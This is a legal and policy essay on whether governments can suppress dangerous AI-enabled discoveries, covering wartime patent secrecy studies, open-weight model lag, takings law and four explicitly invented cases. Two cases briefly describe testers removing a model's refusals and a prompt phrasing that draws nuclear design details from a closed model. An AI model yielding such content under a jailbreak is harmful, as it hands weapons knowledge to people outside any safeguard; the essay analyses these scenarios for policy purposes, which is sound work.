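Secrecy can cause speculation even when no court is involved. *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way* (Pearl, 2026) described "apocalyptic" rumors on the last weekend of November that AI companies had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. The government said nothing in public until days later. Attackers learn where to look from a rumor like this, but defenders learn too little to act on.

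### What patent secrecy did to invention

These cases are well known because suppression failed. When suppression succeeds, the public usually doesn't hear about it, so famous failures are a misleading guide to how often secrecy works. Patent records are better evidence because economists can compare thousands of inventions.

During the Second World War the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. It lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945, apart from those on atomic research. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) identified 8,475 of the affected applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents.

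To test whether the orders worked, Gross listed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. Almost 100 of them came from secret patents. He then counted how often the words appeared in the text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Words from the secret patents were not used more often than the others until 1945, when the orders ended. This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print, but weaker evidence that they kept inventions from the enemy, because a spy would not publish a stolen design.

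Gross also measured whether longer secrecy reduced later citations. Most of the orders ended together, so an invention filed in 1940 had usually stayed secret for years longer than one filed in 1945. He compared secret patents with others of the same technical class and year. When the inventor had no wartime research contract from the government, later patents were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940. He found no such effect for contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers, and no clear effect in the full sample.

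Firms that had a large share of their applications made secret tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without government contracts reacted most. Sales also suffered, judging by the catalogs of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical company. About 10 percent of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946.

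The study has several limits. Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, so the secret patents were unusual to begin with. The patent office started printing citations only in 1947, so the citation data miss some of the earlier follow-on work. Gross also can't be sure whether firms invented less or just kept more of their inventions as trade secrets, although he thinks the strong reaction of small firms suggests they did less research.

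In *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024), de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri studied 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, on which the government had imposed and later lifted secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, so they examined the older public patents on which the secret inventions had built. If a secret radar invention drew on a public antenna patent, for example, they paired the antenna patent with similar ones that had received exactly as many citations by then but had led to an ordinary published invention. Then they counted how many new patents cited each.

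For secrecy orders lasting more than three years, researchers compared 505 older patents that the secret inventions built on with 1,244 others. The patents linked to secret inventions received about 40 percent fewer citations while the orders were in force, and the gap did not close in the five years after the inventions were published. The estimated loss was 29 percent under a statistical method better suited to small counts. A search for patents with similar text, rather than citations, also showed a decline.

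The study's sample omits orders that are still in force, which may cover the most sensitive inventions. Many of the secret patents concerned military hardware such as radar and explosives. Matching also can't rule out every other reason one line of research might have slowed down. But counting only citations from companies that did no defense research gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the decline merely reflects defense contractors filing fewer patents.

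The 40 percent figure suggests that secrecy stopped people from learning about the inventions, as the government intended. But it also reflects harm to American inventors, because de Rassenfosse and colleagues excluded foreign citations, so the inventors who fell behind in their data were American. The effect was strongest more than 1,000 kilometers from the older patent's owner and too small to detect within 500 kilometers, perhaps because people nearby learned through other channels. If AI secrecy worked the same way, researchers near the big laboratories in San Francisco would lose less than those elsewhere.

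The economists found no effect from orders of less than a year, but patents in that period normally stayed unpublished for about two years anyway. AI researchers often post a paper as soon as they finish it, so a delay of even a few months would be a real change for them, and these data don't show that it would be harmless.

### How soon somebody else would find it

Some secrets in cryptography have lasted much longer than others. By 1974 researchers at IBM knew a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis, and they kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. Academics didn't publish it until 1990. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at Britain's code-breaking agency, invented the equivalent of RSA in 1973, but three researchers at MIT independently reinvented it in 1977.

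Models can be quicker to reproduce than ideas. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University trained a comparable model with about $50,000 worth of computing and released it that August. Today's leading models cost far more to train, so few groups could reproduce one, but several companies are trying to match them.

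The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about three to seven months. Two estimates of the gap concern hacking ability, one from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and one from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. For general ability, the research group Epoch AI averaged the gap over the first months of 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score.

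| Estimate | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released in most of 2025 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the leading Chinese model, 177 for the leading American one |

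None of these figures measures how long a rival would need to find a particular attack on a cipher. The true gap could be longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries with unreleased models that were presumably ahead of anything on sale. It could be shorter, because Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and a clever mathematician might not need the best model.

The gap between American and Chinese models would probably change if American companies stopped developing new ones. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States, for example by smuggling chips or training on the answers of American models. Keeping a new American model off the market would also slow Chinese developers if much of their progress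 depends on the United States, but if most of it is their own, they would keep advancing while the Americans waited.

### What a few months are worth

There can be a case for suppression even if it only keeps a secret temporarily. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Uren agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that powerful AI hacking tools can no longer be restricted to well-meaning users. AISI also expects such abilities to spread, but considers the months before they do valuable because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to prepare.

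Suppose a cipher is broken, banks need 180 days to replace it, and attackers can use the method as soon as anyone publishes it. If the discoverer publishes immediately, the banks are exposed for 180 days. If the discoverer instead warns the banks privately and a rival publishes 93 days later, the banks are exposed for only 87 days. But if secrecy causes the banks to start 60 days late, they are exposed for 147 days. If they start 120 days late, they are exposed for 207 days, which is worse than immediate publication. In this example, secrecy helps only if it delays the repair by less time than it delays the attack.

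In 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. He told the main software makers, who prepared repairs in secret for several months and released them together on July 8. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate about the details until August. An outsider guessed them within two weeks and a security firm accidentally confirmed the guess, but by then many networks had installed the repair.

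Replacing a cipher takes longer than installing a patch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their critical systems first, but finishing could take them until mid-2027, nearly seven months after their December statement. That is more than twice the 93 days by which the best Chinese open model trails. Hospitals and local governments will probably be slower. Even so, three months would let many organizations protect their most important systems.

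The government can also give a warning without revealing the method. Geo News reports that Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their moves to stronger encryption after the December 2 announcement. A judge could cite this as evidence that defenders don't need the full paper to start work. The defendant could answer that the announcement has already attracted attackers, and that organizations still can't tell which of their systems to fix first.

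Delaying an open-weight release by a few months can also be useful, because software makers might use the model to find and repair flaws before anyone can run it without safeguards. But the delay needs a purpose and an end date. If nobody repairs the flaws in that time, attackers can still exploit them a little later.

### Costs to defenders and researchers

Secrecy keeps useful information from people who would use it well. A programmer who maintains encryption software for thousands of companies may not be among the few people officials have briefed, and so may keep recommending a weak cipher. Stopping research, as the NSA reportedly asked in 2026, could also keep AI companies from finding the next weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they test their models' code-breaking ability partly because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act." If they stop looking, a foreign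 intelligence service may find a weakness first and would have little reason to warn anyone.

Restricting weights hurts defenders as well as researchers who study the weights. Defenders who can't get an American model may turn to a foreign one. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in, and that Chinese models made up 41 percent of its downloads. If an American order mainly moves users to Chinese models, American developers lose business and the danger remains.

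Compulsory clearances would shut many foreign researchers out of sensitive work, and excluding an expert can help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 over suspected communist ties. After five years under restrictions, he went to China in 1955 and led its missile development. His case was extreme, but a cryptographer who can no longer work in California can take her knowledge to a laboratory in another country.

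### Compensation for a model that can't be released

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A developer could invoke it if an order made an expensive model worthless. Such a claim would matter most outside the patent system, because the Invention Secrecy Act has its own compensation rules.

The leading case on secret information is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data about its pesticides so that it could sell them. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the agency could owe compensation for disclosing data or letting competitors use it. Monsanto had a claim only for data it submitted and marked as trade secrets between 1972 and 1978, because a statute then guaranteed that such data would stay confidential and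 Monsanto had reasonably relied on that guarantee. The Court also refused to block the agency from disclosing the data or letting competitors use it, because Monsanto could sue for money afterward.

Unreleased weights probably qualify as trade secrets, since companies work hard to protect them and their value depends partly on competitors not having them. But *Monsanto* is a poor fit for a ban on releasing them, because Monsanto objected to the government revealing its secrets, whereas a ban would keep the developer's secret and leave it free to use the model internally. The case would help a company more if the NSA demanded an early look at its findings, promised confidentiality and then passed them to a competitor. A company should therefore get any such promise in writing.

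A developer challenging a ban on release would normally have to show that the restriction went far enough to count as a taking. Courts consider how much money the owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it invested, and what kind of action the government took. The precedents mostly favor the government. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers, even those that people already owned, because the owners could still keep them or give them away. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), it denied compensation to gold mines that the government had closed during World War II to free miners for more urgent work. The government had not occupied or used the mines, and it could make the same argument about a laboratory it had ordered to stop research.

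A temporary ban would be even harder to challenge. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A company that had to hold back a model for 60 days for a repair would have little chance of compensation, although an AI company could lose most of its lead in that time.

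The developer would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government took the weights for its own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required compensation when officials demanded part of a farmer's raisin crop, and held that the government must pay for personal property it takes, just as it must for land. A company could argue that copying its model onto government servers is a similar taking, even though the company still has the original.

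How the company could prove its loss would depend on how it had planned to make money. If it had planned to sell access, it could point to customers and prices. If it had planned to give the weights away, it would have to estimate the indirect income it lost, perhaps from support contracts or from developers building on its technology. A university group that wanted to share a model for research might have lost almost nothing that a court could measure in dollars.

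## Four worked cases

All four cases are invented, including the people, dates and test results, but the law is real and stated as of December 2026. In each case, officials want to stop a disclosure that the other side will make unless someone persuades or compels it not to.

### Invented case 1: a proof that weakens encryption

On Monday, March 1, 2027, two mathematicians and a graduate student at an American university write to the makers of the main web browsers. They have used a commercial AI model to prove that a widely used cipher is weaker than anyone thought, and a computer has checked the proof. They estimate that an attacker would need a month and $20 million of computing to read messages protected by a single key. They will post the paper on March 11. The university paid for the work, nobody on the team has a security clearance, and nobody has applied for a patent. An NSA official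 hears about the paper on March 1 and has 10 days to act.

She should start by asking the three authors to delay the paper by 60 or 90 days. She can explain which systems will take longest to repair, but she shouldn't hint that the university's federal grants depend on the answer. All three have to agree, because any of them could post the paper alone. She should also call the AI company, which may have a copy of the proof in its records of the team's conversations with the model and could stop the model from helping another customer find the same attack.

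Officials lack most of the legal means to compel secrecy here. They can't classify the proof because the government doesn't own or control it. They can't get a secrecy order without a patent application, although one would become possible if the university's patent office filed before the paper appears. Nuclear secrecy rules don't cover the subject, and export rules generally exempt published research. The NSA is considering clearances and an early look at findings, but these would not help unless they became binding. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* notes that compulsory clearances would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s. Reuters, which supplied the story, could not establish how widely the agency would apply its rules, so they might not cover universities.

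The government could still ask for an injunction. No statute authorizes one here, so the government would have to prove that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The computer-checked proof settles whether the mathematics is right, but officials would also need evidence of who would pay for the attack, how soon it could start and what the attackers would read.

The price of the attack weakens the government's case, because a foreign intelligence service with $1 billion to spend could attack only 50 keys. That would be serious for an embassy or a weapons manufacturer, but it would not expose everyone's bank account. A judge would ask why the government couldn't just warn the most likely targets privately and help them change their encryption first.

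The team's best defense is that its paper is plainly speech and that silencing three people would not keep the secret, since other customers can ask the same model the same question. The team could add that AI companies publish such results themselves. L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* reports that Anthropic announced that an earlier model had found theoretical weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms. The government could fairly answer that those findings, unlike this one, did not threaten systems in use.

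A judge might stop publication for a week or two to study the evidence but would probably refuse a longer order. More likely, nobody sues, and the team immediately announces that the cipher is weak and agrees to hold back the proof for 60 days.

The outcome would reverse if the NSA had paid for the work under a contract that gave the government the results and required its approval before publication. Officials could then classify the proof and hold the authors to their agreement.

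### Invented case 2: open weights that help with a biological weapon

On April 5, 2027, a Colorado company announces that it will publish the weights of its newest model in 21 days. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but government testers with an early copy removed the refusals in an afternoon. The testers then had 120 volunteers with no laboratory training attempt a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as making a biological weapon. Of the 60 volunteers who used the new model, 24 succeeded, compared with 9 of the 60 who used search engines and the best open-weight model already available.

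Officials cannot use classification or secrecy orders, for the same reasons as in the first case, and nuclear secrecy law does not cover biology. They can ask the company to wait, but the White House's voluntary review reportedly exempts open-weight models, so the company has made no promise they can hold it to.

The best compulsory route is an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. It would require a license before any foreigner could receive the weights, and since the company can't publish weights for Americans alone, it would stop the release. The Commerce Department could send the letter within a day. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and did not need to. The Miami Herald reported that the June letter threatened "prompt criminal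 and civil penalties," so the company would be unlikely to ignore a similar one.

Export law fits this case better than it fit Anthropic's, because anyone abroad who downloads published weights receives the model itself. The company would answer that the export rules exempt software published for everyone. In response, the department could add such models to its list of controlled items and exclude them from the exemption, as it once did with encryption software. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department could in principle have tried listing Anthropic's models too.

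The company could also argue that Congress never clearly gave the department this power. It could cite Rep. Liccardo's 2026 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, which says the June order appears to be a "significant new application" of export controls.

**If weights are not speech,** the government needs only a sensible reason for the restriction, and the experiment easily provides one. The company would have to rely on export law, and the government would probably win there too, especially if it had changed the list first.

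**If weights are speech,** the judge would probably apply strict scrutiny, because this model is dangerous for what it explains to people.

Even then, the experiment would help the government. Mark and Scher point out that a restriction does not have to be perfectly tailored, and the Supreme Court has accepted one aimed at the speech "most likely" to cause the harm. An order based on this model's test results is therefore easier to defend than a rule covering every model above a certain size. They also expect judges to find AI-assisted biological weapons less speculative than a loss of human control over AI.

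But a letter with no deadline and no prompt court review would probably fail for that reason alone, because courts require both safeguards when officials license speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Officials could follow that advice by having the letter expire after 30 days unless a judge extends it. This would help them considerably if weights are speech, with little downside otherwise.

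The company's best factual defense is that people can already get the same help elsewhere. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) reports that even skeptical observers rated it highly. The testers gave their second group an existing open model to account for this defense. If that group had used only search engines, the experiment would have shown that AI helps novices, but not that this release would help them more than existing models do.

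Most likely, the letter arrives within days and the company starts negotiating, perhaps offering access through its own servers, where it can block dangerous answers. If it sues instead, the ruling could well depend on whether model weights count as speech.

If 22 people in the second group had succeeded instead of 9, the new model would have helped only two more people out of 60. The case for suppression would then fail, because the government would have no good evidence that blocking the model prevents anything.

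### Invented case 3: a patent on a cheaper training method

A start-up with 14 employees and no government funding files a patent application on February 1, 2027. Its method cuts the cost of training a model that can break into computer networks by itself from $40 million to $2 million. The founders plan to explain the method at a conference on May 3, 91 days after filing. They are free to post it online until an order arrives, so officials may have less time than that to act.

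Because the founders applied for a patent, the government could impose a secrecy order without a judge's approval. It could also use an export letter to stop them from giving the method to foreigners, but the letter would be harder to apply to a public talk. The government can't classify the method because the company developed it with its own money, and an injunction would require far more evidence than a secrecy order.

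The defense agency needs only its own opinion to get the order, but it should prepare evidence in case the founders sue. Officials would have to explain why publishing the method is dangerous, since the method itself doesn't attack anything. Suppose it cuts the cost of training a hacking model from $40 million, which 30 organizations in the world could spend, to $2 million, which 3,000 could. Publication would then increase the number of potential owners a hundredfold, and some of the new ones might be criminals. Officials should also test whether the method makes it equally cheap to train models that find and repair flaws. If it does, secrecy would also keep a useful tool from many defenders.

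It doesn't matter here whether weights are speech, because the order would forbid the founders to describe their method in words or code.

A secrecy order would hurt this company more than it would hurt a large AI developer, because a small company may need to license the method or sell itself to someone who wants it. A buyer will expect to examine the method before paying, and the founders can't show it without permission. The founders should first request permission to disclose it to particular investors and buyers, which would probably help them sooner than a lawsuit.

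The founders' best way to get the order lifted is to show that the method is already public. They could also challenge the order under the First Amendment, but the government could lift it before a court ruled.

Probably the order arrives before the conference, the founders cancel their talk, and the patent office lets them show the method to a few named people. The order would probably remain in force for at least a year, mainly because getting a court to rule on one is so hard.

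If a founder had posted a full description on March 1, before the order arrived, the government would almost certainly have lost.

### Invented case 4: a closed model that reveals nuclear weapon details

At 9 a.m. on June 1, 2027, an outside tester tells a large AI company that phrasing a question a certain way makes its model give what look like nuclear weapon design details. The company keeps the model's weights private and has no plans to release them. Its staff can't tell whether the details are correct. If they are, each transcript is a secret document that the staff should not share. Millions of people already use the model, so the government can't take days to respond.

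The company should immediately block the whole subject and call the Department of Energy. If the company refuses, the nuclear secrecy law is the government's best legal option, even if the model assembled the details from public sources. Zhang and Henderson say that the secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena the company to evaluate the model's answers. The Attorney General could also ask a judge for an injunction, which a statute expressly allows in this case.

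As a backup, the Commerce Department could issue an order aimed at the model's answers. Harvard Law Review suggests that such an order would avoid one problem with the June letter, since the company clearly releases each answer to a user. The June letter covered whole models and did not say which controlled information they might produce. Here the department could identify that information, at least in a classified attachment. The patent and ordinary classification routes add nothing, because nobody has applied for a patent and the government did not pay for the model.

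Suppose experts with clearances ask a model the same question 200 times. It refuses 188 times and answers 12, and the experts find that one answer contains a correct detail that is still secret. The government could tell a judge that anyone who keeps asking will eventually receive it. The company could reply that an ordinary user has no way to know which of the 12 answers to trust. That is a fair point, but a foreign weapons laboratory could probably identify the correct answer, and foreign governments are a large part of what the law is meant to guard against.

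The government would have to present much of this evidence in secret, to lawyers with clearances. It would also have to help the company's engineers block the answers without telling them which answer was correct. Blocking the whole subject solves that problem but also blocks some harmless questions about nuclear history.

The company could obey an order to block these answers without changing or deleting the weights, so the order's legality would not depend on whether weights are speech. Even if the answers are speech, the government has a strong reason to restrict them, and the restriction would leave users free to ask about almost everything else.

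An order to switch off the whole model would be much harder to justify. If neither the weights nor the answers are speech, the government would still need to show that the law lets it suspend a whole product over a few answers. If either is speech, the company could argue that blocking those answers is less restrictive, and it would probably win unless users kept getting around the block.

The company's best defense against prosecution is that it had no reason to expect such answers and acted as soon as it learned of them. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors often use the Espionage Act even when a leak involves nuclear secrets. They cite Ben-Ami Kadish, an American charged in 2008 as an agent for Israel after sharing documents that included nuclear weapons data. His case is very different from that of a company whose product accidentally reveals something to a tester.

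The company would probably block the answers within hours without a lawsuit, and government experts would test the block the following week. If the company refused, the government could probably get a temporary order that evening and a longer one after a hearing. But the order would protect the secret only from users of this model. Zhang and Henderson ask whether restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest relying more on measures that apply at later stages of making a weapon. Better protection of plutonium and enriched uranium would help no matter which model someone used.

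The government would lose its main legal basis if its experts found that it had already declassified every correct detail in the answers. The company could then restore the answers, although it might prefer not to.

### How the four cases compare

The last column gives the estimated chance that an order would survive the first ruling by a judge who had heard both sides. For the patent case, it gives the chance that the order would remain in force for a year despite a challenge. These percentages are the author's judgment, because no court has decided a case like any of these.

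| Invented case | Best compulsory route | What the government must show | Time to a binding order | Chance of holding up (author's judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof that weakens encryption | Injunction without a statute | Sure, direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Hours to two days after suing | 10% |
| 2. Open weights, if weights are not speech | Export-control letter | Authority under export law and a sensible reason | About a day | 60% |
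| 2. Open weights, if weights are speech | Export-control letter | Authority under export law, a compelling interest, no less restrictive way of serving it, and procedural safeguards | About a day | 20%; 40% if the letter has a short deadline and prompt court review |
| 3. Patent on a training method | Secrecy order | A defense agency's opinion that disclosure would be detrimental | Weeks or months, with no fixed deadline | 80% |
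| 4. Nuclear details, order to block the answers | Injunction under the nuclear secrecy law | That the answers contain Restricted Data and that users are about to receive it; probably also grave harm | Hours after suing | 85% |
| 4. Nuclear details, order to switch off the model | The same injunction, or an export-control letter | The same, and that blocking the answers would not work | Hours to a day | 35% |
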